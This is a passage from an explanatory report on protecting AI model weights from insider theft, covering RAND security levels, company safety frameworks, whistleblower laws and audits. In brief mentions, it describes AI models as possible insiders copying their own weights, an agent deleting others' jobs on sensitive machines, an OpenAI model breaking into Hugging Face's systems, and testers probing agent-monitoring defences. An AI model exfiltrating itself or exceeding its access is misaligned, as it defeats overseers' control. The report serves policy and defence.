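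The draft applies several of the remedies above in a much stricter form. The weights would live in "weight enclaves", small isolated zones inside a network with no link to the outside world. Only code that had passed testing and carried a valid digital signature could run there. The connections out of each enclave would physically lack the bandwidth to carry the weights out, so a theft would fail even if every other defence failed. Critical operations would need two people's approval, and staff would fall into five grades, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring for those nearest the weights.

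Thiergart and colleagues also count AI models as possible insiders, since a model running inside the company could try to copy its own weights out. The defences overlap a good deal with those against human spies, but this draft includes none designed specifically for AI models.

### Weights in a chip's memory

Encryption protects weights in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can use them. Someone with enough control over the machine may then be able to read them from its memory. *Confidential computing* addresses this by running the model inside an isolated part of the hardware that even the machine's administrator can't read. The isolated part holds the decryption key and releases it only to code that the company has approved.

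RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, although it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. In May 2024, OpenAI proposed a version of it, trusted computing on AI chips.

The technology still had gaps as of the 2026 draft. Thiergart and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips relied on the computer's main processor to keep other programs out of the chip's memory, when the chip should be able to refuse access on its own. Makers of commercial chips also did not promise protection against physical attacks. And a thief might combine several permitted operations to reveal something that none would reveal alone.

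Even perfect hardware would protect the weights only as well as the approved code does. If the company approves a program that prints out the weights, the sealed chip will run it, so someone has to check each program first. That is manageable for a chatbot, which runs the same program all day, but harder for research, where a researcher may write a new program every hour.

### What the protection costs

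Saunders blamed OpenAI's weak security on its wish to maintain "research velocity", and the remedies would slow research. Popular debugging and interpretability tools that give users the full weights break RAND's SL3 rules, so companies would have to rewrite them or stop using them. At SL3, security staff would also review sensitive actions in advance, which RAND admitted could cause significant delays. The SL5 draft would require encrypted disks for any transfer too large for an enclave's narrow connection, which Thiergart and colleagues concede might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

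The security staff cost money too. RAND's SL3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the company, whichever is larger. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, so it would have needed about 39 people. SL4 calls for about 100.

A company that could adopt only a few of these measures would probably do best to start with the ones most researchers would hardly notice, such as deleting stray copies, letting unused permissions expire and sending logs to a separate system. Sealed rooms and day-long waits slow research a great deal.

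#### Watching the staff

Some of the measures also intrude on people's lives. At SL3, RAND recommended background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights. At SL4, it recommended a programme like the one the US military uses to judge who is reliable enough to work with nuclear weapons, along with occasional integrity tests for employees. The SL5 draft adds restrictions that continue after someone leaves the company.

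Nearly everyone under this scrutiny would be innocent. Suppose a monitoring system flags 90% of thieves and only 2% of honest employees, and 1 in 1,000 employees is a thief. Among 300 people, it would flag an average of about six honest employees and 0.27 thieves, so only about 1 flag in 23 would be correct. These figures are invented, but any search for something rare has this problem. A manager who treats each flag as proof of guilt will mostly punish honest employees. Egress limits and hardened interfaces don't require anyone to guess who is honest, which is a good reason to rely on them first.

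#### Secrecy and dissent

Strict secrecy can silence people who are worried about safety. If only 40 people may discuss a model, a safety researcher outside that group may never learn that the company skipped a test. Software that detects leaks of weights can also reveal who emailed a journalist or a regulator. Former staff whose contracts forbid them to disclose secrets may be afraid to say anything, particularly if the contract is vague about what counts as a secret.

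The search for insider threats could make this worse, because a critic and a potential thief can look alike to a security team. RAND noted that a spy might appeal to employees who want the company to be more open or think that AI is advancing too fast. Some people who raise safety concerns hold those views. RAND also wanted staff to report suspicious behaviour, and cited a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of smuggling out data, people had noticed something worrying before the arrest. An employee who argues with managers about safety might well worry colleagues.

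Saunders wanted both better security and more freedom to speak, and these aims are mostly compatible. An engineer can report a rushed safety test without having a copy of the weights or revealing how the company stores them. A company can therefore tightly restrict access to the weights and still promise in writing not to punish staff who take safety concerns to its board or a regulator.

At SL3, RAND recommended an easy way for staff to report any security risk to the company's leaders, who would have to investigate. At SL4, it recommended that staff also know whom to contact outside the company, such as the FBI, if a senior official seemed to be involved in improper access to the weights. Those channels would suit an engineer who found GPT-4 in an open folder, but they were not designed for one who thought the model itself was unsafe to release.

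## What do AI companies now promise to do against theft by their own staff?

RAND could only recommend such measures. By late 2026 the leading AI companies had publicly promised some of them, mostly in safety frameworks, which set out how a company will handle severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI lists controls on its employees and contractors but doesn't say which of these people it could stop from stealing a model. Anthropic does, but it excludes the employees who work most closely with the weights.

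### Anthropic's "sophisticated" insiders

Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels. It designed the third level, ASL-3, mainly for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company first used ASL-3 in May 2025, when it applied the protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

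Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the security half of ASL-3 should leave the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers include criminal gangs, corporate spies and "internal employees", but a footnote divides the employees into two groups. Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic" insiders, who have no permanent or temporary access to the systems that process weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who have permanent access or can request temporary access.

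"Sophisticated" therefore describes a person's access, regardless of their skill. A researcher with no hacking experience would be a sophisticated insider if they could ask to use a machine that runs the model, while a skilled hacker in the finance department would be a basic one.

Under that definition, the promise would probably not have covered Saunders himself. He studied the inner workings of OpenAI's models, which is hard to do without access to systems that process weights. Many of the "hundreds of other engineers" may have been in the same position. Suppose a company has 400 engineers, and 250 of them can use such systems or request access. The promise covers the other 150. If only 30 could use the systems or request access, it would cover 370. The promise therefore covers the fewest people at companies that give out access freely, where theft is also easiest.

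Anthropic has controls that would hinder a sophisticated insider, though it doesn't guarantee they would stop one. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission is temporary. Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold weights, though in May 2025 it called these limits preliminary. It said 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to do. Saunders had complained about bypasses at OpenAI, and Anthropic evidently had some too, though it did not say whether any gave access to the weights.

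### Two reasons for leaving them out

Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so it covered an engineer with access who stole a model for money. Anthropic widened the exclusion the same month it activated the standard.

Anthropic gave its reason in the changelog of the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It was concerned that large numbers of people would get a model without safeguards and use it to make weapons. It thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that reliably defeats its safeguards, than through theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal a model, so they did not significantly affect the risk.

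That argument works if the thief keeps the files or sells them to a single rival. It is much weaker if the thief publishes them, because anyone with suitable hardware could then run the model without safeguards. Anthropic couldn't recall the published weights, whereas it can fix a jailbreak after discovering it. It isn't very reassuring that only a few employees could do this, since one is enough.

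In 2025 Anthropic said that models at this level did not warrant protection against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state hackers. In its February 2026 risk report, it gave a different reason for not providing that protection, which was that doing so "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both reasons can be true, but the second is more useful to an outsider because it describes the state of the defences.

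The exclusion was still there in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's post on the 186-page report, relays Anthropic's statement that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers. Anthropic expects the problem to get harder as it adds data centres of uneven security and as attackers get better AI. It also expects theft of the weights to become more tempting as it closes the other routes to a model without safeguards. The company listed ten controls, including two-person approval and egress limits, but redacted caveats on six without saying which. Readers therefore can't tell whether the control that matters most against insiders has a known weakness.

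Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting whom it can't stop. A rival that names no exclusions may have exactly the same gap.

People outside Anthropic also work near its weights, because Claude runs on cloud services owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, points out that ASL-3 is supposed to withstand corporate espionage teams, which would include teams at those three companies. Anthropic requires its cloud partners to have equivalent controls, including protections against insiders. It could also reply that a cloud engineer with access to the machines is a sophisticated insider, and so falls outside the commitment, but the commitment would then cover theft by fewer people.

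### Plans for 2027

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following unilaterally". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that under the original policy Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

Anthropic's strictest language about insiders is in its recommendations. It thinks that once AI can do the work of a company's researchers, even malicious employees with the highest level of access should not be able to use that AI to cause a catastrophe. The controls should bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO", and are mainly meant to stop staff from misusing or secretly altering a model inside the company. To prevent theft at that stage, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to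 RAND's SL4. It thinks AI could plausibly reach that stage as soon as early 2027.

Anthropic's own plans are more modest. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as of 19 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) aims by 1 January 2027 to move towards "eyes on everything", which would mean keeping central records of all its critical AI development and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. By July 2027 it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of security improvements. Anthropic calls such goals public targets rather than hard commitments.

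This kind of monitoring depends on complete records. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee whose AI use was not logged and who set AI agents to work on a group of very sensitive machines. One agent deleted a large number of other jobs, and the report notes that people found out only because of the deletion. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so no missing files would reveal a theft.

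Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists projects the company was considering in February 2026. One was a trial system in which all staff, even those doing research and training, would work with models through APIs, without access to the raw weights. This would have dealt more directly with the problem Saunders described. Another was continuous vetting for people in high-risk roles. In April the company chose two other projects, a small prototype of an isolated research environment and a way to check that a model's outputs came from a particular set of weights.

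Anthropic had the API idea by October 2024, when it planned to give researchers tools "without direct access to model weights" (Anthropic, 2026). If fully carried out, this plan would stop most of its researchers from copying a model by running a program beside it. The isolated environment could also help. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much they slowed people down, and it planned to move some models into isolated environments for actual use soon.

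### OpenAI's list of controls

OpenAI makes its most specific current promises in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI says it screens employees and contractors, trains them regularly and monitors its systems for unusual activity. Access to unreleased weights requires approval from more than one person, and the company keeps detailed logs. People also need authorisation to work with the weights through an interface. OpenAI reviews that authorisation regularly, and the interface limits how fast they can use it. Models run in sandboxes, closed environments that restrict outgoing data by default.

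The list covers all employees and contractors. If everything on it had worked in 2023, an ordinary engineer would have found it very hard to take GPT-4. But OpenAI gives no numbers, such as how many people can copy the weights, how many must approve a request or how much data can leave. It also doesn't say which attackers its defences should stop, so a reader can't tell whether it believes it could stop an engineer who already has access.

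The word "unreleased" is also ambiguous. The more sensible reading is weights that OpenAI has not published, since customers never receive the weights. That covers nearly all of the company's important models. If the word instead means the weights of models not yet on sale, GPT-4 would have lost this protection on 14 March 2023, when its weights were still well worth stealing.

OpenAI bases a model's security requirements partly on how dangerous the model is. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The requirement for safeguards during development is more relevant to theft, because an engineer can copy a model long before its release. However, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, notes that OpenAI had not yet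 specified what a Critical model would require.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. Eleven days later, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had reduced standing privileges (permissions that are always in force), removed shared services that might be vulnerable and isolated risky programs from the internet. It also planned to revise its Preparedness Framework.

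OpenAI made these changes mainly to contain its own models, after one of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. They should also help against human thieves, since an engineer with fewer permanent permissions can open fewer files. The work caused what OpenAI called "great cost and delays to frontier research", including a two-week pause in one kind of training. Saunders had accused the company of refusing to slow its researchers down for security. It did slow them down in August 2026, but only after the Hugging Face break-in.

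### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Linwei Ding stole from Google, so the company has reason to worry about its own staff. Its AI division, Google DeepMind, published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. The framework is based on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Since February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) has recommended a security level for each.

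Google borrowed those levels from RAND. In 2025 it recommended roughly SL2 for models that could help with biological or computer attacks, and a higher level for models that could speed up AI research. RAND's SL2 includes no defences designed for insiders, so a company could follow the recommendation for a dangerous biological model without taking any measures aimed at its own engineers. Version 3.1 of Google's framework adds a stricter "Security Level 2+", which may narrow that gap. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomes the new level but criticises the framework for relying on Google's internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

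In its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta promised to let only a small number of experts access any model it judged to pose a critical risk, and to protect such a model from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The access limit would prevent the situation Saunders described, but only for models Meta had already put in its most dangerous category, which probably would not have included GPT-4.

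xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said in its own 2025 framework that its security was good enough to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. An engineer acting alone is a non-state actor, so read literally the promise covers staff, though xAI did not mention them there.

### A duty to publish or a duty to protect?

Anthropic narrowed its promise in May 2025 by editing a footnote. A company can't change a law on its own, but the American laws mainly require it to publish a plan and let the company decide how strong to make it.

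California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". The law therefore covers insiders, but it sets no minimum level of security. A company could write that 300 engineers can read its weights and that it logs who does, then keep its word without making theft any harder.

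The duty to comply still matters, because OpenAI's June 2024 post did not oblige it to keep the multi-party approval it described. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53, so California could seek a penalty if the company stopped requiring the approvals without changing the document. The risk of a penalty also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague.

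SB 53 does less about thefts that have already happened. Developers must report certain serious safety incidents to the state, but the theft of model weights, including by an employee, counts only if it leads to death or injury.

New York's RAISE Act, which closely follows California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Like California's law, the act mainly requires developers to publish a plan and follow it. According to GovAI, the laws in California, New York and the EU built on the companies' voluntary frameworks, which helps explain why the laws require documents that the companies were already writing.

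The European Union's AI Act goes further by setting a standard that companies must meet. It requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and the machines it runs on, although "adequate" leaves a lot of room for argument.

Companies can choose to sign the EU's code of practice as a way to meet the duty. Signatories set a security goal that names the attackers their defences should stop, which must include insiders. The suggested measures include background checks on people who could gain access to unreleased weights, regular reviews of who has that access, and limits on how many people can reach the weights without a hardened interface. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

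OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. OpenAI's framework follows the code's headings closely, but the company describes it as a public summary, so the version it gives regulators may name the attackers that the public one omits. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers some insiders but excludes those with the most access, and European regulators may have to decide whether that is adequate.

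### Recruits from the CIA and the FBI

The companies are also hiring people who know how spies recruit. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* article of 24 November 2026, which relied on a person familiar with each company's plans. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security since August 2025, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

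Anthropic said in the documents for its stock market listing that it has been, and expects to remain, a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" (quoted by Constantin). It also warned investors that foreign states and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Companies also list hypothetical dangers in such documents, but Anthropic said the false applications had already happened.

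Former intelligence officers can help a company spot a false applicant or notice that someone is being blackmailed. They don't change which files an engineer can open. In the earlier invented example, 300 people with access gave a 26% chance of at least one thief in a year. If better vetting halved each person's 1 in 1,000 chance of turning thief, the figure would fall to

1 − 0.9995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.14, or 14%.

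Vetting would have to be extraordinarily good to match a cut from 300 people to 10, which reduced the figure to about 1%.

### Would these promises have stopped "hundreds"?

Some of the companies' promises, if kept, would prevent hundreds of engineers from being able to take the weights, while others would only make a theft easier to notice.

| Promise | Made by | Effect if kept |
|---|---|---|
| More than one person must approve access to weights | OpenAI, Anthropic | Prevents theft by a lone engineer, unless there is a way around the approval |
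| Limits on outgoing data | OpenAI, Anthropic | Prevents a quick theft over the network; a slow one may still succeed if nobody notices |
| Only a small number of experts have access | Meta, for models it judges critical | Prevents it for everyone else, if the software enforces the limit |
| Fewer standing privileges | OpenAI | Reduces how many people can open the files |
| Screening and intelligence hires | OpenAI, Anthropic | Reduces how many people would try |
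| Monitoring of staff and systems | OpenAI, Anthropic | Makes a theft easier to detect |

Two-person approval is the most important promise, because both companies make it and it would stop an engineer from acting alone. But Saunders spoke of engineers getting past controls, and even if a company kept this promise, hundreds of engineers could still have access to the weights through a forgotten backup.

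Independent ratings do little to show whether a company has such a hole. The best known is the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. For its 2025 editions, a panel of experts used public documents and companies' survey answers to grade the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The security of model weights was not one of the six, so a good grade is weak evidence that staff could not steal a model. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but limits it to checking whether the company followed its own procedures.

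A better promise would be about results. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* asks companies to commit to making sure "it's really hard even for staff to download the model weights", and to announce when skilled testers have tried a particular attack and failed. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they use such testers, and in 2024 Anthropic planned to have them simulate insider attacks. To answer a claim like Saunders's, a company could publish whether testers who started with an ordinary engineer's account managed to reach the weights and copy them out.

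## Could anyone outside OpenAI check the claim?

Nobody outside OpenAI can check Saunders's claim from public information. The company holds the records that could settle it, and Saunders described the flaws in a single sentence. An investigator with access to those records could probably still test much of what he said, but no American law passed since he testified requires anyone to investigate what happened between 2022 and 2024.

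### Why there was only one sentence

Saunders told the senators that OpenAI gave every departing employee a "restrictive non-disparagement agreement", a contract not to criticise the company. According to Hendrix's transcript, anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity in the company, and anyone who signed could not reveal that they had. At a fast-growing start-up, equity can be worth more than years of salary. Saunders did not say in that answer whether he had signed.

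The agreement had probably stopped restraining him by September 2024. According to a letter to Altman from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (Office of Senator Warren, 2024), OpenAI told other senators in July that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for current and former employees. The company said it had informed staff in May and updated its documents in July.

But a promise not to criticise an employer is different from a duty to keep its secrets. OpenAI's changes made it safer for a former engineer to say that the company's security was poor, but saying, for example, that a particular backup server ignored permissions could still have broken a confidentiality agreement. Toner told Hawley at the hearing that she would elaborate as far as she could "without breaching any confidentiality obligations". Saunders gave no reason for being brief, though he may well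 have had the same worry.

A precise account of the security flaws could also have helped thieves. Mitchell had a similar concern when Blumenthal asked how companies could keep illegal images out of their training data. She said techniques existed for finding such material, but declined to describe them in case "malicious actors" were watching, and offered to follow up privately. Saunders could also have offered to discuss the flaws privately, but he is not known to have done so.

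### What staff had already asked for

Saunders signed a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which is attached to his written testimony. The signatories argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

They asked companies to commit to four principles. A company would not ban criticism of it over risks or punish critics through their equity. It would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It would let staff speak publicly about risks as long as they protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

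The anonymous route would have suited Saunders's claim best. He could have given the name of the server, the dates and the number of people with access to an independent organisation, which could have checked these details without publishing them. OpenAI introduced an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in March 2024, a month after he resigned.

On 1 July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about a complaint they had filed over the company's contracts. They alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and that staff needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also said that the agreements were confidential and that staff had to give up rewards Congress had created for whistleblowers. If the SEC had upheld every allegation,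 it would have established that the contracts were unlawful, but this would not have shown that engineers could reach GPT-4.

The complaint prompted Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, to write to Altman on 1 August. He asked how many times since the start of 2023 employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, what the information was, and whether OpenAI had agreed. A full answer would have included any request by an engineer to tell the FBI about an open folder of weights.

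Warren and Trahan wrote a week later, asking how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and what had come of them. OpenAI's answers to these two letters are not known to be public.

### Weak security may break no law

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts. Toner told the subcommittee that many worrying practices at AI companies were not illegal, so nobody could be sure those laws applied. She described an employee having to guess whether a problem was "enough of a financial issue" for the SEC to protect them.

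Saunders's claim fits this gap well. An AI company that leaves its model open to its own engineers is mainly being careless with its own property, whereas a hospital that leaves patients' records open to all its staff may break privacy law. An engineer who reported OpenAI's lapse to the government in 2023 might have had to argue that the company had misled investors about its security, and there is no public evidence that it had.

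California's general whistleblower law would have been little help. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this general law leaves out contractors and protects employees who report violations of the law, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law. Saunders asked for protection that also covered suspected harm to society, and for a clear point of contact in government who would understand the problem and could act on it. An observer from Princeton CITP agreed that focusing on what was legal or illegal would put off many important issues.

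### What California changed

SB 53, the California law that makes large developers publish safety frameworks, also protects whistleblowers. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a company may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a "catastrophic risk". This is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

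The theft of GPT-4 would almost certainly not have qualified. It would have cost OpenAI a great deal, but the law does not count a fall in a company's share value as damage, and a thief would most likely have used the model for business, fraud or propaganda.

The law also leaves unclear which employees it covers. It protects those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, which for this purpose include a theft of weights that causes injury or loss of property. LawAI notes that a court could read this to include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only part of a safety team. The law would probably have covered Saunders, who was an alignment researcher, but it might not cover an engineer who found the same open folder while working on the billing system.

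SB 53 gives staff a better way to report a company that breaks its published promises. Any employee can report a violation of the law, and a large developer violates it by failing to follow its safety framework or making a materially false statement about doing so. OpenAI's framework now requires more than one person to approve access to unreleased weights, a promise the company had not made in 2023. If an engineer found today that 300 colleagues could open an unreleased model's weights without approval, they could reasonably report it as a violation.

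This part of the law would probably not apply to GPT-4 even now, because it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. RAND put GPT-4's training at thousands of GPU-years. NVIDIA's A100, a leading chip of early 2022, could do at most about 10²² calculations in a year, so even 9,000 GPU-years would come to

9,000 × 10²² = 9 × 10²⁵,

which is just under the limit.

The public might learn very little from a whistleblower's report, because California exempts such reports from its public records law. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information, so a reader might learn that several employees had reported problems but not which company they worked for. The attorney general can also pass reports to lawmakers or the federal government.

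LawAI also points out that the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, that the law does not expressly protect someone who goes public even when danger is imminent, and that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The law might therefore not protect someone who, like Saunders, described a danger to senators on camera.

The law does meet one request Mitchell made at the hearing, that companies tell staff when and how to report problems. SB 53 requires them to notify covered employees of their rights. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticized the law but welcomed the posting of rights in workplaces. Illinois has adopted similar whistleblower rules, which take effect in January 2027.

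### A federal bill that fits the claim

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would close much of the gap. It would protect people who report an "AI security vulnerability", defined as any security lapse that could allow someone to acquire advanced AI "by theft or other means". They would be protected even if no theft occurred and the company broke no other law. The technology would have to be at or above the state of the art at the time of the lapse, as GPT-4 was for at least part of the period Saunders described.

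The bill covers current and former employees and contractors. They could report to a regulator, the attorney general, a member of Congress or their own managers, and no contract could waive their rights. An employee who lost their job for reporting could get it back, with twice the wages owed. If the bill had been law in 2023, an engineer who found GPT-4's weights in an open folder would have had a clear right to report it.

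Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. His co-sponsors included Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn, who had all questioned Saunders's panel. The Office of Senator Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups have urged the chair of the committee responsible for the bill to back it. But Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026), last updated in June, lists no action since the bill went to that committee on the day Grassley introduced it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

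The bill would protect a person who reports a lapse, but it wouldn't require anyone to investigate, so the public might still not hear about a flaw. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, wants the bill to also protect people who go public when other routes have failed, and to ban the use of confidentiality agreements to discourage reports.

### Auditors in Illinois

A whistleblower law works only if someone inside the company notices a problem and decides to report it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds an outside check by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. It is the first American state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee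 cannot depend on the result.

The auditor will check whether the company follows the law and its own safety framework, including the framework's provisions for protecting unreleased weights. The company must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, though it can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and forbid copying. An auditor who checked the permissions on a model's files could find the kind of flaw Saunders described.

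But the law doesn't tell auditors to try to break in. They could confirm that OpenAI has a two-person approval system, test 50 requests, find that two people approved every one, and still miss an unprotected copy of the model on a server that nobody mentioned. The law does require a detailed assessment of "internal controls", but auditors use that term for much more than access controls. The act's own example is whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the rules.

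The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, which could include almost every useful detail about an open folder. It must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it safely can. The act appears to let even the state's attorney general see only a redacted version. The public might therefore learn that the auditor found a serious departure from the framework without learning that hundreds of engineers could have taken a model.

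Some critics doubted that private auditors would be qualified. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, as saying nothing in an early draft would stop "my next-door neighbor" from being one. Lawmakers then required auditors to have expertise. A representative of TechNet, an industry group, still objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements. Subjectivity is less of a problem for access to weights than for most safety questions, because the number of accounts that can open a file is a matter of fact.

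### Assessors inside the companies

A staff member from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to secure and monitor its AI agents. METR reported finding "several novel vulnerabilities". Like Saunders's sentence, that summary leaves out what the flaws were and who could have used them. It is still better evidence than an insider's recollection, because it comes from a deliberate search that found flaws, but it concerns Anthropic's defences against AI agents rather than theft by engineers.

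In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The six could notice an open folder much as Saunders might have, and they would be freer than he was to tell the public that a serious flaw existed.

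OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. All four are better known for studying AI models than for testing who can open a company's files, so a flaw in the controls on access to weights might fall outside their work. They could still find one by accident, particularly Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, as Saunders did.

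METR has also found ways to tell readers about evidence they can't see. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the danger from AI agents. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR said it had seen five passages that Anthropic kept from the public and had tried to mark conclusions based on private evidence. A report on OpenAI's old security could handle private evidence the same way.

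However, METR might not be the ideal choice to investigate Saunders's claim. It used to be called ARC Evals, and it published a staff profile of Saunders under that name. METR would at least have to disclose the connection.

### What a real check would need

An investigator would do best to first ask Saunders in private which flaws he meant and how he knew about them, and then compare his account with OpenAI's records. Without his account, OpenAI could search three years of records in the wrong place and honestly report that it had found nothing.

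| Evidence | What it could show | Why it might not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Permission records from August 2022 to February 2024, with every change | How many accounts could open GPT-4's files, and for how long | They may miss ways around the permissions |
| Access and network logs | Whether anyone opened the files or sent them out | OpenAI may have deleted old logs, and a thief may have altered them |
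| Reports of past penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and lists of known bugs | Whether OpenAI knew about the flaws, and when it fixed them | The testers may never have tried an ordinary engineer's account |
| Interviews with security staff, including those who have left | Whether an alarm would have gone off | Memories fade, and former staff may fear breaking confidentiality agreements |

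Suppose Saunders says that a storage folder containing the weights was open to the whole research group, and the permission records show that it was open from 3 November 2022 to 20 March 2023, or 137 days. The group had 310 accounts, but only 40 people had approval to read the weights. The investigator would then have confirmed that 270 people could access the weights without approval during that time. To find out whether they could have stolen the weights, the investigator would check whether an ordinary account could have sent terabytes of data out of the network at the time.

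Logs showing that nobody copied the files would not refute Saunders, who said only that theft was possible. To disprove his claim, OpenAI would need evidence that the route was closed or that only a few people could have used it.

Checking the claim gets harder every year because companies often delete logs after a fixed period, staff leave, and engineers replace old storage systems. An investigation in late 2024 would have had a much better chance of succeeding than one in 2027. The Senate Judiciary Committee could have asked OpenAI to preserve its records, and it had the power to subpoena them.

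It is less clear who should have checked the claim. In 2024 the closest to a suitable agency was the US AI Safety Institute, which had just agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models, but that agreement covered what the models could do rather than who could steal them. California's attorney general can now receive reports from staff at AI companies, but LawAI warns that the state needs to develop the expertise to assess them and that the law doesn't guarantee confidentiality to the people who make them. A suitable agency would need security specialists, the power to see records, and a way for people like Saunders to talk to it without risking a lawsuit.

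### Inspection in private

Mitchell suggested at the hearing that government staff could sign confidentiality agreements and audit companies from the inside. This would reveal more than asking witnesses to describe flaws in public, because inspectors could see server names, account lists and test results that a company couldn't safely publish. Companies are also likely to share more with inspectors who can't pass the information on to rivals.

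The public then has to trust the inspector, because it can't check the work itself. An inspector who depends on a company for access or fees may be reluctant to embarrass it, and even an honest inspector may miss something. A mistaken "all clear" could do more harm than no inspection, because people would stop asking questions. Toner expected government testing of models to happen behind closed doors and thought that was reasonable, but she said Congress would have to keep asking the testers whether they had the access, money and staff they needed.

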